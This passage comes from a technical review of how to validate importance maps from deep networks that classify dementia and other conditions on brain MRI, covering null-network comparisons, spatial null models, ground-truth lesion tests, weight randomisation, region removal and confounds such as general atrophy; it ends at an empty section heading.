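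Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia* and added three null comparisons. They collected T1-weighted scans from seven sources, covering 854 patients with dementia and 854 controls matched by site, age and sex. Their convolutional network reached an area under the curve of 0.908 on people who were not in its training data. They computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, kept only the positive scores and averaged the maps of the 697 patients the network classified correctly.

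Their reference was a new meta-analysis of 394 experiments from 124 articles. It included frontotemporal dementia and dementia with Lewy bodies, but most of the scanned patients had probable Alzheimer's disease, so even a perfect map of this network would not match the reference completely.

For the null comparisons, they changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- They trained a network of the same design to tell men from women. It did this well, with an area under the curve of 0.956.
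- They gave the network random weights and no training.
- They kept the dementia network but replaced each scan with random noise that had the same mean and standard deviation.

They expected none of the three to produce maps significantly associated with dementia. The table shows each map's correlation with the meta-analysis and the result of a masking test.

| Source of the map | Cross-correlation with the meta-analysis | Average fall in predicted probability when masking |
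|---|---|---|
| Dementia network | 0.64 | 0.231 |
| Sex classifier | 0.41 | 0.009 |
| Randomised weights | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| Randomised images | 0.12 | −0.001 |

The importance map from a network that had learned nothing reached a correlation of 0.40 with a dementia meta-analysis, and the map from a network trained to predict sex did no better. Many readers would take a reported correlation of 0.40 as a moderately successful validation, even though a network can reach it without learning anything about dementia.

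Some of this agreement probably comes from the anatomy in the scans. Leonardsen and colleagues expected the untrained network's map to follow the brightness of the image, and so the shape of the brain. Empty space may also contribute. Their formula sums over all voxels in the volume, and if these include the background, even unrelated maps will correlate. A null comparison accounts for such effects even when nobody has identified them, because they affect the null maps in much the same way.

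The excess over the null is still real information. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation that each map has in common with the reference, which is 41% for the dementia network and 16% to 17% for the sex classifier and the untrained network. The Dice overlaps point the same way. Leonardsen and colleagues raised the threshold on both maps step by step, so that only the highest values remained. The three null maps overlapped with the reference less and less, as the chance formula predicts for shrinking masks. The dementia map's overlap levelled off, so its highest scores really did tend to lie where the meta-analysis had its highest values. (The Dice formula printed in the paper lacks the factor of 2. Anyone comparing its overlaps with those of Wang and colleagues would need to check which version the researchers calculated.)

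The dementia map had a correlation of 0.64 with the reference, and the most important regions in both were the nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the parahippocampal gyrus. Leonardsen and colleagues were surprised that the hippocampus was missing. They suspect that the network detects atrophy from the gaps around a structure, and that its wide filters spread the relevance into neighbouring tissue. A reader who looked only for the hippocampus might have rejected the map despite its correlation with the reference.

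### Masking and prognosis

The masking test in the table needs no reference map. For each correctly classified patient, Leonardsen and colleagues found the voxel with the highest score, replaced a cube of 15 by 15 by 15 voxels around it with noise, and ran the dementia network again. They did this for 20 cubes, each time moving to the highest remaining score. The predicted probability of dementia started at 0.89 on average. Averaged over the 20 steps, it was 0.231 lower with the dementia network's own maps and barely changed with the other maps.

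The three null maps are useful because noise might disrupt a network wherever it is placed. It evidently did not, since cubes placed using the null maps had almost no effect. Leonardsen and colleagues had also used random cubes of noise during training, which should make the network less sensitive to the noise itself.

They warn that this test is circular, because the regions that are important to a model will naturally drive its predictions. This objection is fair if the test is meant to show that the regions matter in dementia. As a test of faithfulness, it is less circular than they suggest, because an explanation method could easily have marked regions that the dementia network did not use, and the masking would then have failed.

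The masking test also separates the maps more sharply than the correlation with the meta-analysis does. The sex classifier's map correlates with the meta-analysis nearly two thirds as strongly as the dementia map does, but the masking test shows that it is almost useless for identifying what the dementia network relies on.

In a third test, Leonardsen and colleagues asked whether the maps contain information beyond the network's prediction. They took 1,138 people with mild cognitive impairment, none of whom were in the training data, and predicted who would progress to dementia over periods of up to five years. At five years, age and sex alone gave an area under the curve of 0.515, close to guessing. Adding the dementia network's output raised this to 0.889, and adding 64 variables derived from the importance maps raised it to 0.903.

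The last step is small but statistically significant (p = 0.035), and the researchers say the evidence that the maps add something is modest. The test is demanding because future diagnoses don't depend on anyone's beliefs about the hippocampus. But an importance map also contains some of the anatomy of the scan it came from, which could help the forecast whether or not the map is faithful. Repeating the analysis with 64 variables from the sex classifier's maps would show how much of the gain any anatomical summary could provide.

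### Null maps that preserve smoothness

Retraining networks takes time, and some researchers have only the finished maps. They can generate null maps directly from these, but the obvious method is misleading.

The obvious null comparison is to shuffle the values at random among the voxels or regions and recalculate the agreement, but shuffling destroys the map's smoothness, or spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. Neighbouring voxels in a smooth map largely repeat each other, so the map contains far fewer independent pieces of information than voxels. With 400 independent regions, a correlation of 0.10 would be significant at the 5% level. If smoothness leaves only as much information as 12 independent regions, the correlation has to reach 0.58.

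Burt, Helmer and colleagues (2020), in *Generative modeling of brain maps with spatial autocorrelation*, generated random maps of the cortex with realistic smoothness and correlated them in pairs. A standard significance test, which treats all of the nearly 30,000 points as independent, gave a significant result for 91% of the pairs, even though the maps were random.

There are two main ways to make null maps that keep the smoothness. Alexander-Bloch and colleagues (2018) introduced the spin test in *On testing for spatial correspondence between maps of human brain structure and function*. It relies on the fact that software can inflate each half of the cortex into a sphere, as ENIGMA Toolbox's *Spin permutation tests* describes:

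1. Project one of the two maps onto the sphere.
2. Rotate the sphere by a random angle, and give each place on the cortex the value that has landed there.
3. Calculate the agreement between the rotated map and the other map, which stays in place.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often a rotated map agrees at least as strongly as the original.

*Integrating brainstem and cortical functional architectures* describes a rotation test for maps divided into regions. The test rotates the centre of each region and matches the rotated centres to the original ones. To calculate the p-value, it adds 1 to both the number of rotated maps that do at least as well as the real one and the total number of rotations. If 312 of 10,000 rotated maps did at least as well, the p-value would be 313 / 10,001, or 0.031.

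The same rotated maps can test any of the four statistics. *Mapping developmental patterns of intrinsic timescale* uses them for rank correlations and for differences in means between groups of regions, which is a form of enrichment. Kong, Spreng and colleagues (2025), in *A network correspondence toolbox for quantitative evaluation of novel neuroimaging results*, use them for Dice. Some overlaps in their examples pass the test but are small compared with others involving the same brain network, so they recommend considering an overlap's size as well as its p-value.

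The spin test works only on the surface of the cortex, a serious drawback for Alzheimer's disease because it leaves out the amygdala, the ventricles and, in most software, the hippocampus. Burt and colleagues also point out that the rotated maps have gaps. The cortical surface has a hole where it meets the deeper structures, and each rotation moves that hole.

Their own method, BrainSMASH, creates new maps instead of rotating the old one, and it works for three-dimensional images too. It describes smoothness with a variogram, which gives half the average squared difference between two points as a function of the distance between them. In a smooth map, the variogram is low at short distances and rises. In pure noise, it is flat. The documentation, BrainSMASH's *Approach*, lays out the steps:

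1. Calculate the variogram of the original map.
2. Shuffle the map's values at random, which removes both the pattern and the smoothness.
3. Replace each value with a weighted average over its k nearest neighbours.
4. Calculate the new variogram, and find the numbers α and β for which β times the new variogram plus α comes closest to the original one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other values of k, and keep the k that fits best.
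6. Multiply the smoothed map by √|β| and add random noise multiplied by √|α|.

The resulting map is about as smooth as the original, but its high and low values are in random places. Researchers generate a thousand or more of these maps and use them in the same way as the rotated maps.

Burt and colleagues revisited two findings with this method. Across 180 cortical regions, the main pattern of gene expression correlated at −0.43 with distance from the primary visual cortex. The standard test gave a p-value of about two in a billion, but a quarter of the surrogate maps correlated at least as strongly. The second finding, a difference between sensory and association networks in an MRI measure related to myelin, remained significant, though its p-value rose from less than 0.0001 to 0.01.

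Markello and Misic compared many such null models in 2021 by generating pairs of unrelated smooth maps and counting every significant correlation as a false positive. Tests that ignore smoothness produced far too many false positives. Tests that used rotated or generated maps produced fewer, but still more than they should. NiSpace's *Null map performance* follows the same design.

### When a spatial null is too strict

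Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling*, conclude almost the opposite, that the spin test and BrainSMASH are too conservative. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a false positive. Markello and Misic treat each average brain map as one random draw from many possible maps, so they count a chance correlation of 0.3 between two unrelated draws as a false positive. Wang, Peng and colleagues treat the average map of a population as fixed, so they consider a correlation of 0.3 between two such maps real, whatever produced it.

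One example compares the thickness of the cortex with the depth of its folds in 900 healthy young adults. Across 180 regions of the left hemisphere, the two average maps correlated at 0.127. The spin test gave a p-value of 0.21 and BrainSMASH gave 0.23. Resampling the participants many times and recalculating the correlation gave a 95% interval from 0.123 to 0.131, so by this method the correlation is clearly not zero.

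Both results can be correct because the tests measure different things. Resampling shows whether the correlation would still be there in other people, while the spatial tests show whether unrelated maps of the same smoothness would often correlate as strongly. The spatial tests are the relevant ones for validating an importance map. Average maps from hundreds of people hardly change from sample to sample, so even the untrained network's 0.40 would probably pass the resampling test easily.

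Wang, Peng and colleagues identify a real weakness of the spatial tests. Both assume that a map is equally smooth everywhere. An importance map with a sharp peak in the temporal lobe and little elsewhere clearly violates this assumption. When smoothness varies across a map, or the map has few regions, the null maps' correlations spread widely and the tests miss genuine relationships. A nonsignificant spin test over a few dozen regions is therefore weak evidence that the importance map and the reference are unrelated.

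A third test, SPICE, needs two maps from each person. It averages the correlation between each person's own two maps, then compares this with the average after pairing people's maps at random. Applied to importance maps, it would test whether a patient's map resembles that patient's own atrophy more than someone else's. In simulations, SPICE had virtually no power to detect people whose two maps were both high or both low across the whole brain. This would be an advantage for importance maps, because with layer-wise relevance propagation the total importance rises with the network's output.

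### Choosing the null

Each null map keeps some properties of the original map and removes others. If the original agrees with the reference better than the null maps do, the properties they share can't fully explain the agreement.

| Null comparison | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled scores | The values | Does the map agree better than scattered noise would? |
| Rotated or generated maps | The smoothness | Does it matter where the high scores are? |
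| Trained network, noise as input | The network and the explanation method | Does the agreement require a brain in the image? |
| Untrained network, real scans | The anatomy and the explanation method | Does the agreement require training? |
| Network trained to recognise sex | The anatomy, the explanation method and training on brain scans | Does the agreement require training on dementia? |
| Reference maps of other patients | The pattern that patients share | Does the map follow the individual? |

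The spatial nulls can't replace the network nulls. The untrained network's map is not in a random place, because it follows the anatomy of the scans, and the reference follows the same anatomy. It could therefore beat nearly all rotated or generated maps and pass the test with a low p-value. Passing would correctly show that the position of its high scores matters, but the explanation would be anatomy and not dementia. (Randomising a network's weights also has a second use, as a test of whether an explanation method responds to the network at all.)

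The most informative null for testing whether a network has learned the disease is a network that has learned something else from the same scans. Leonardsen and colleagues used one sex classifier, which doesn't show how much the figure of 0.41 would vary with retraining. If 19 retrained null networks all scored below the dementia network, the p-value would be 1/20, or 0.05. Researchers should also put the null maps through every step they apply to the real map. If they search 850 combinations of smoothing and threshold for the real map, they should do the same for each null map and compare the best scores.

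Sex classification is also a fairly easy null task to beat. Ageing and dementia affect many of the same regions, so maps from a network trained to estimate age would probably match a dementia meta-analysis better than maps from a sex classifier do. Leonardsen and colleagues had such a network, since they started training their dementia network from the weights of a published brain-age model. Comparing the dementia maps with that model's maps would show how much of the gap between 0.41 and 0.64 is specific to dementia.

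## Whether the scores are reliable

A null comparison can show that an importance map matches the literature better than an untrained network's map does, but not that the map is faithful to the network, because the literature describes only the disease. Four other tests need no knowledge of the disease. Researchers can train a network on a task where they already know which part of the image matters, replace the clinical network's weights with random numbers, retrain it from a new starting point, or remove parts of the scan.

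### Artificial lesions

In a ground-truth test, researchers build a task in which they know where the predictive signal is. They train a network on the task, apply an explanation method and measure how much of the importance falls where the signal is.

The simplest way to build such a task is to add the signal to the images. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise slices of brain scans to which they had added two small circular lesions. They then trained further networks with the same lesions on a background of smooth random noise. Accuracy averaged 94% on the brain slices and 98% on the noise.

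Some of the eight explanation methods worked much better on one dataset than on the other, even though the datasets differed only in their background, which was either brain slices or noise. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation did well on brain slices and less well on noise. Guided backpropagation mostly reproduced the background. The plain gradient did relatively well on both, although it also marked lesions in brain slices that had none.

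*Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification* uses a harder task. Every slice contains artificial lesions, and the network has to recognise whether their shape is regular or irregular. The slices come from 1,007 healthy adults.

McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, built a counterpart for functional MRI. Their artificial images belong to three classes. Some active regions appear in one class, some in two and some in all three, and the correct map for each class shows how far it differs from the average of the three. The models' maps varied widely in quality, even between models that predicted about equally well. Training the models on inputs with small disturbances designed to mislead them improved the maps.

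The ground truth in these tests marks where the data contain information, but the model doesn't always use all of it. If a network in McClure and colleagues' task relied only on the region unique to each class, a faithful map would leave out the shared regions and score lower as a result. A good ground-truth task therefore has to force the network to use the whole signal.

### Real scans with a known answer

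Adding lesions also turns the task into spotting an artificial pattern, and a method that succeeds at this may still fail on ordinary anatomy. Siegel and colleagues therefore left the scans unchanged and constructed the number that the network had to predict. They used data from 45,760 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and ten standard measurements of single regions, including the volume of the left hippocampus, the brightness of the putamen and the thickness of the postcentral gyrus.

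The raw measurements would make poor targets, because brain regions vary together. A network could estimate hippocampal volume from the size of the ventricles, and nobody could then tell whether a map that marked the ventricles was right. The researchers removed the shared variation in four steps:

1. They collected measurements of other regions (99 for targets deep in the brain and 444 for targets in the cortex), leaving out everything that described the target structure itself.
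2. They ran a principal component analysis on this collection. It produces components c₁, c₂ and so on, which are weighted sums that capture the main ways in which the regions vary together, such as overall brain size.
3. They fitted the target measurement y to the first k components, y = b₀ + b₁c₁ + … + bₖcₖ + e, and kept the residual e, the part that the components can't predict. This residual is the corrected measurement.
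4. They increased k until the voxels that correlated with e were concentrated in the target region, which they judged by eye.

The brain stem needed 15 components, and the area of the gyrus rectus, a fold above the eyes, needed 425. For the hippocampus, the correction raised the share of significantly correlated voxels that lay in the target area from 11% to 90%.

The researchers then checked the result by setting the target region to zero in every scan and training new networks on the masked images. A network explained 72% of the variation in corrected hippocampal volume when trained on whole scans, but only 4% when the hippocampus was masked. For most other targets the figure fell to zero, but for the brain stem it was still 31%. The method description gives two different widths for the extra margin around the masked region, 20 millimetres and 2 millimetres. If the margin was 20 millimetres,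 the check shows only that the signal lies within that distance of the target.

The masking check can also miss regions that the network uses. Suppose measured hippocampal volume H is the sum of a part G that varies with the rest of the brain and a local part L. The corrected target is L, which equals H − G. The best network measures the hippocampus and subtracts an estimate of G that it gets from other regions. Those regions do not predict L by themselves, so the masking check finds no signal in them. If G and L vary equally, the hippocampus alone explains half of the variation in L, and the hippocampus together with G explains all of it. G is a suppressor variable, an input unrelated to the target that a good model uses because it cancels noise in another input.

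Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement. They argue that in medicine, explanation methods should prioritize regions directly related to the target. That is reasonable for someone looking for biomarkers, but it is a different standard from faithfulness. The main text treats importance far from the target as an error, but it is not always one.

### How the methods performed

The table covers eight of the ten targets. The true-positive rate is the share of people for whom the target was among the three highest-scoring regions. A random ranking would put the target in the top three for at most about 3% of people. The false-positive rate is the share of people whose map had very high scores more than two centimetres from the target. Scores count as very high if they are above the 99th percentile of the scores in and around the target. The range for relevance propagation covers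 four standard sets of rules.

| Target | True positives, SmoothGrad | True positives, Grad-CAM | False positives, SmoothGrad | False positives, relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 99% | 71% | 1% | 11–45% |
| Putamen, brightness | 99% | 0% | 1% | 26–48% |
| Caudate, volume | 100% | 84% | 0% | 29–59% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 99% | 6% | 0% | 41–72% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 99% | 0% | 4% | 86–99% |
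| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 100% | 14% | 22% | 63–86% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 99% | 68% | 5% | 23–35% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 99% | 61% | 2% | 8–22% |

The hippocampus result is the most worrying for Alzheimer's research. Grad-CAM ranked the hippocampus among the top three regions in only 6% of people, even though the network was predicting its volume. Using an earlier layer with finer resolution raised the figure to 65%, so coarse resolution explains part of the low ranking. But with that layer, the figure for the caudate fell from 84% to 8%.

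*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* reports a similar weakness. A radiologist judged that 37 of 150 Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional network marked the slice containing the lesion, and that none marked the lesion's core. This result is weaker evidence against Grad-CAM because the network may have based its predictions on something other than the lesion.

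Siegel and colleagues also measured localisation as the share of a map's total importance that falls inside the target region. Averaged over the tasks, SmoothGrad scored significantly higher than every version of relevance propagation and Grad-CAM.

Suppressor variables could account for some of relevance propagation's false positives. A network could use the ventricles, for instance, to estimate general atrophy. But suppressor variables can't account for all the false positives, because the false positive rates varied with the choice of propagation rules while the networks stayed the same. Gradient times input, which is equivalent to the basic propagation rule, also did well on these networks.

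The more elaborate rules therefore seem to cause the problem. Siegel and colleagues suggest three reasons: the rules favour sharp boundaries, such as between tissue and fluid, they reduce or discard negative contributions, and extreme brightness values inflate the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution (2026)* adds that some propagation rules can assign importance to an input that has no effect on the output.

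For example, this can happen in a small network that computes a = x + y and b = x, then outputs a − b, which equals y. With x = 3 and y = 1, the output is 1. The basic rule passes 4 to a and −3 to b, and the contributions to x cancel, so x gets 0 and y gets 1. A rule that keeps only positive contributions ignores b and passes the whole output to a. It then divides that output between x and y in proportion to their values, so x gets 0.75 and y gets 0.25, even though the output does not depend on x.

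Böhle and colleagues preferred β = 0 for their Alzheimer's maps, which is a positive-only rule of this kind. Two of the four rule sets in the table use it in most layers, and their false-positive rates for the hippocampus were 44% and 72%. The rates may not be exactly the same for Böhle and colleagues' network, which was smaller and classified patients instead of estimating a volume. But they are a good reason to repeat the original analysis with another method.

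### Signals in several places

Alzheimer's disease affects many regions at once, so Siegel and colleagues also combined corrected measurements into two "artificial diseases". In one, a person counted as a patient if their postcentral gyrus was thick (above the 60th percentile) and their hippocampus was small (at or below the 40th). The researchers left out everyone in the middle range for either measurement. The other disease combined a large gyrus rectus with a small caudate.

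About a quarter of the remaining people were patients, so a network that labeled everyone healthy would be right about 75% of the time. A network that measured only the hippocampus, even perfectly, could do no better, because about half of the people with a small hippocampus were controls. The networks reached 80% and 83% accuracy, so they must have used both regions to some extent. This makes the combined region a fair ground truth.

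In the next task, the network estimated the volume of white matter hyperintensities, which are lesions that appear as bright spots on FLAIR MRI and are associated with stroke and dementia. Their locations vary between people, and the UK Biobank supplies an outline of them for each person. The network explained 93% of the variation in volume. SmoothGrad located the lesions better than the other methods, though less sharply in individual people than it had located single regions. The ground truth is less certain here than for the corrected measurements because lesion volume tends to rise with age and atrophy, so the network could have used some information from elsewhere in the brain.

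The last task was to estimate age. The researchers took the 17 highest-scoring of 101 regions in each person's map and counted how many were among 17 regions that a large review had linked to ageing. A random choice would match about three. SmoothGrad's overlap was high, but a faithful map could have a low overlap. This test is the same comparison with the literature that the rest of the study was designed to avoid, as Siegel and colleagues acknowledge.

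### Photographs and ventricles

Much of the reputation of relevance propagation and Grad-CAM comes from tests on photographs. When Siegel and colleagues applied the same methods to 7,769 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, the ranking reversed. Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM put a large share of their importance on the labelled object, and SmoothGrad put a smaller share there.

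The researchers conclude that the two methods suit photographs, where objects have clear edges, but not brain scans, where the relevant differences are often faint and gradual. This is plausible, but the tests differed in more than the type of image. The ground truth for a photograph was the outline of the object, but a network may also use the background, and a method that correctly showed this would be rated lower. The researchers also kept only positive scores for photographs but used absolute values for brain scans.

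The contradictory maps in multiple sclerosis fit the same division between methods. The researchers compared 142 patients with matched controls. Relevance propagation, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation gave the area around the ventricles more importance in patients than in controls, which would mean the network mistakes patients' enlarged ventricles for a sign of age. SmoothGrad, DeepLift and gradient times input gave it less importance in patients, which would mean the network has learned to discount the enlargement.

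SmoothGrad measures sensitivity and relevance propagation measures contribution, so in principle both could be right. Large ventricles could add years to the estimated age even if the network no longer responded to further enlargement. But DeepLift also measures contribution, relative to an average scan, and it agreed with SmoothGrad. Relevance propagation did comparatively well when the target was ventricle volume. This is weak evidence in its favour, because a method that marks the ventricles in every task would also do well there.

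### Limits of the study

Siegel and colleagues ran their main tests on one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and found the same pattern in a second, DenseNet-121. They did not test transformers, which combine information from distant parts of an image starting in the first layer. They used only structural MRI. For relevance propagation, they used only default rules, and they accept that rules adapted to brain scans might work much better. None of the tasks was to diagnose dementia, so applying the ranking to an Alzheimer's network is an extrapolation, though a more reasonable one than from photographs.

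No direct replication or rebuttal seems to have appeared by late 2026. The most relevant newer evidence is *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, in which Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 methods on photographs and ten sets of two-dimensional medical images. SmoothGrad ranked first overall for ResNet-50, but seventh for CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with text, and second to last for a standard vision transformer. The images include no brain MRI, and the ranking relies on indirect measures instead of a known signal. Still, these differences make it risky to assume that SmoothGrad is the best choice for a transformer trained on brain scans. *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, a University of Tübingen project running from 2026 to 2028, is meant to test explanation methods on more types of network with corrected measurements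 of this kind.

### Randomising the weights

Weight randomisation tests a method on the network that researchers want to explain, whereas ground-truth tests use a substitute task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced the test. Adebayo and colleagues computed a saliency map, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, computed the map again and compared the two. If the map barely changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

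Several popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation, while the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. As Kowsar and colleagues summarise it, maps could look alike even after randomisation or when the network had learned from shuffled labels. An untrained convolutional network still responds to edges, so a method that mainly follows those responses will draw the outlines of the image whether or not the network has been trained.

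Passing this test is weak evidence that the scores are reliable, because a method that generated random scores using the weights as a seed would also pass. Grad-CAM passed, but it usually missed the hippocampus in Siegel and colleagues' experiment.

It is also hard to say how much randomisation should change a map. *AdaptAD* multiplies each gradient by the voxel's brightness and takes the absolute value. Randomisation does not change the brightness, so the maps before and after share a factor. If brightness and gradient vary equally across voxels on a logarithmic scale, the logarithms of the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5 even when the gradients are unrelated. In that case, 0.5 is the lowest correlation one could expect.

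*AdaptAD* ran the check on the group maps of 30 people and concluded that its maps reflect more than image contrast. It randomised only the final classification layer and the small set of weights added to a pretrained network. The check can therefore show that the maps depend on what the network learned from the Alzheimer's data, but not how much of the pattern comes from the unchanged pretrained part.

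Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used a more demanding comparison. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs and added a faint watermark to some of the photographs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful clue. In a second, half of each group had it, so it didn't help distinguish them. A third training set had no watermarks.

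The networks learned different things. The network trained with the watermark as a clue had an area under the curve of 0.92 on similar photographs, but 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was equally common in cats and dogs. The network trained with the useless watermark stayed at about 0.89 in every test. But the importance maps hardly reflected this difference. In all three versions, the watermarked area had about twice the image's average importance. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been a clue or useless in training explained only 2% to 3%.

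The methods gave the watermark the most importance in the networks trained without it. This need not be an error, because the unfamiliar mark slightly reduced those networks' accuracy. The comparison between the clue and the useless watermark is harder to explain without an error in the scores. An equivalent mistake in a brain scan would be to mark the border of the hippocampus as important because it is a conspicuous edge, whether or not the network uses it. Clark and colleagues tested integrated gradients and two versions of relevance propagation, among others, but not SmoothGrad. Their study used photographs, and methods can rank differently on brain scans.

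### Retraining from a new starting point

Training begins with random weights and presents the scans in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks, often with nearly the same accuracy. Comparing their importance maps shows which features depend on chance. A frontal region that has a high score in only one of five runs is a poor candidate for a biomarker.

Maps from different training runs may disagree because the networks rely on different regions, in which case all the maps can be faithful, or because the explanation method is unstable. If the method uses random noise, as SmoothGrad does, researchers can repeat the calculation on a single network, and any variation between those maps comes from the method.

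Agreement between runs does not prove accuracy either. Siegel and colleagues trained a second brain-age network from new starting weights and repeated the comparison in multiple sclerosis. Relevance propagation again gave the ventricles more importance in patients, while SmoothGrad again gave the ventricles less, so the two methods still contradicted each other. Every run shares the method's preference for edges and any shortcut in the training data.

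Some researchers average the maps from several runs, as *AdaptAD* does with three. This makes the maps look more stable. Suppose half of the variation in each map is common to all runs and half is specific to one. Maps from two single runs then correlate at 0.5, but two averages of three runs each correlate at 0.75. The average helps show what such networks tend to rely on, but it is less useful to a hospital that uses one of the networks, because that network may differ from the average.

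### Removing regions

The most direct test of faithfulness is to remove a region the map marks as important and see whether the prediction changes. In Leonardsen and colleagues' masking test, for example, the dementia network's own maps identified the influential tissue far better than the null maps did.

Removing a region creates an image unlike any in the training data, so the network may react to the strange image rather than to the missing information. Because a black hole can look like atrophy, removal can even reverse the result. If researchers blacken a patient's shrunken hippocampus, the predicted probability of disease may rise, and they would conclude that the hippocampus had counted against the diagnosis. Researchers can remove random regions of the same size for comparison, and they can make the image more natural by filling the removed region with another person's tissue, as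 in the swap test.

The starting image also affects the result. A deletion test starts with the full image and removes the most important pixels first, whereas an insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and adds them first. Kowsar and colleagues found that the two tests can rank methods differently. On the standard vision transformer, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score for photographs, but its deletion score, where lower is better, was about twice that of another method.

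Redundancy is also a problem because, as with occlusion, removing one hippocampus may barely change the network's output if it can rely on the other. Researchers can remove groups of regions together, but there are many combinations to test, with 4,950 pairs among just 100 regions.

Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 to retrain the network after removing the image regions scored as important. The new network trains on images with these regions missing, so such images no longer differ from its training data. But it can also learn to use whatever information remains.

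The earlier example of the hippocampus and a parietal region shows the difference. The two regions are correlated, and the best linear classifier gives the parietal region no weight. The table shows the area under the curve after replacing one region with its average value.

| Region removed | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Hippocampus | 0.50 | 0.74 |
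| Parietal region | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The original classifier depends entirely on the hippocampus, and its performance falls to chance without it. After retraining without the hippocampus, the classifier uses the parietal region instead, and performance drops by only a third as much (0.12 instead of 0.36). A researcher who looked only at the retrained result would underestimate how much the original classifier relied on the hippocampus. If the parietal region carried exactly the same information, retraining would hide that dependence completely.

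Removing regions without retraining the network is the better test of an importance map, provided that the altered images are realistic enough. Removing a region and then retraining shows how much information about the diagnosis that region adds to what the rest of the brain provides. Siegel and colleagues used retraining correctly in their masking check, because they wanted to know whether other regions contained the signal.

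Retraining also introduces a problem if each person's own importance map determines which voxels to remove. The removed areas may then have different shapes in patients and controls, and the new network could learn the diagnosis from those shapes. Removing the same atlas region from everyone mostly avoids this, but it is slow. Each network in the masking check took about two days to train, so testing 100 regions would take about 200 days of computing, and several times as long with repeated runs to measure chance variation.

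## Atrophy, scanners and preprocessing as confounds

Masking can confirm that a network relies on the hippocampus, but it can't show why the hippocampus differs between patients and controls in the data. Alzheimer's disease is one possible reason, but age, other brain diseases, the scanner and the preprocessing software can also change how the hippocampus or the ventricles look. A network that relies on one of these other effects can therefore produce an importance map that is faithful and matches the disease.

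### General atrophy

Normal ageing, vascular disease and dementias other than Alzheimer's, such as frontotemporal dementia, often shrink the hippocampus and enlarge the ventricles. If a network had learned only to estimate how much tissue a brain has lost, its importance scores would be mostly concentrated in the temporal lobes and around the ventricles, much as an Alzheimer's reference map predicts. The network would also classify fairly well, because patients have usually lost more tissue than healthy people of the same age.

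Hwang, Abdulkadir and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Alzheimer's disease neurodegeneration from typical brain ageing using machine learning*, measured this overlap using the volumes of 145 brain regions in 4,054 people aged 48 to 95. A linear classifier trained on 718 patients and 718 controls gave each person an Alzheimer's score. A second linear model, trained on the controls, estimated each person's age, and the researchers subtracted the person's real age to get a brain-age gap. The score and the gap correlated at 0.56, so brains that looked old for their age also tended to look like those of Alzheimer's patients. The middle temporal gyri, among other regions, change with both ageing and Alzheimer's disease.

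The researchers then selected the groups mainly by amyloid, with tau as an extra requirement for some people, instead of by symptoms alone. They also trained the age model on both groups together, so that regions damaged by Alzheimer's disease predicted age poorly. After both changes, the correlation fell to 0.06. The new Alzheimer's score tracked amyloid and tau about as well as the old one but tracked cognitive test results less closely, which suggests that the old score had partly measured ageing. Some of the fall must come from the new age model, though, so we can't conclude from 0.06 that the Alzheimer's score is free of general atrophy.

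Three comparisons help show whether a network detects Alzheimer's disease or general atrophy. Matching patients and controls by age keeps the network from using age to tell them apart, but it doesn't remove other causes of atrophy. Scans of people with other dementias are more informative, because a network that detects general atrophy would classify these people as having Alzheimer's disease too. However, reliable diagnoses are hard to get. Tinauer and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 71% to 87% and a specificity of only 44% to 71% for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease in living patients, so a training group labelled "Alzheimer's" probably includes some people with other dementias. Researchers can also check whether the network still separates patients from controls who have the same total brain volume.

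### Correcting too much

Researchers often do that last check by regression, predicting each regional volume from total brain volume and keeping only the residual. But Alzheimer's disease shrinks the whole brain as well as the hippocampus, so the correction removes part of the disease effect. Correcting for head size avoids this problem because the skull doesn't shrink with the brain.

Suppose patients fall below controls by 1.6 standard deviations in hippocampal volume and by 0.8 in total brain volume, and the two volumes correlate at 0.6 within each group. If researchers correct hippocampal volume for total brain volume using a regression fitted to controls alone, the gap shrinks to 1.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.12. The correction also reduces the standard deviation within each group to 0.8, so the groups now differ by 1.12 / 0.8 = 1.4 standard deviations. If the researchers instead fit the regression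 to equal numbers of patients and controls together, the slope is steeper, because the disease has shrunk both volumes in the same people, and the corrected difference falls to 1.17 standard deviations.

Both corrected figures show only whether the hippocampus has shrunk more than atrophy in the rest of the brain would predict. A network that loses accuracy after the correction may have relied on general atrophy, but in these patients the disease caused some of that atrophy.

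Age corrections should also be estimated from controls alone, as in Dyrba and colleagues' study, but some controls are in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease. In Hwang and colleagues' symptom-based group, 47 (27%) of the 171 controls with a clear amyloid result were positive. The share of such people rises with age, so a correction for "normal" ageing also removes a little of the disease's effect.

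### Scanners and sites

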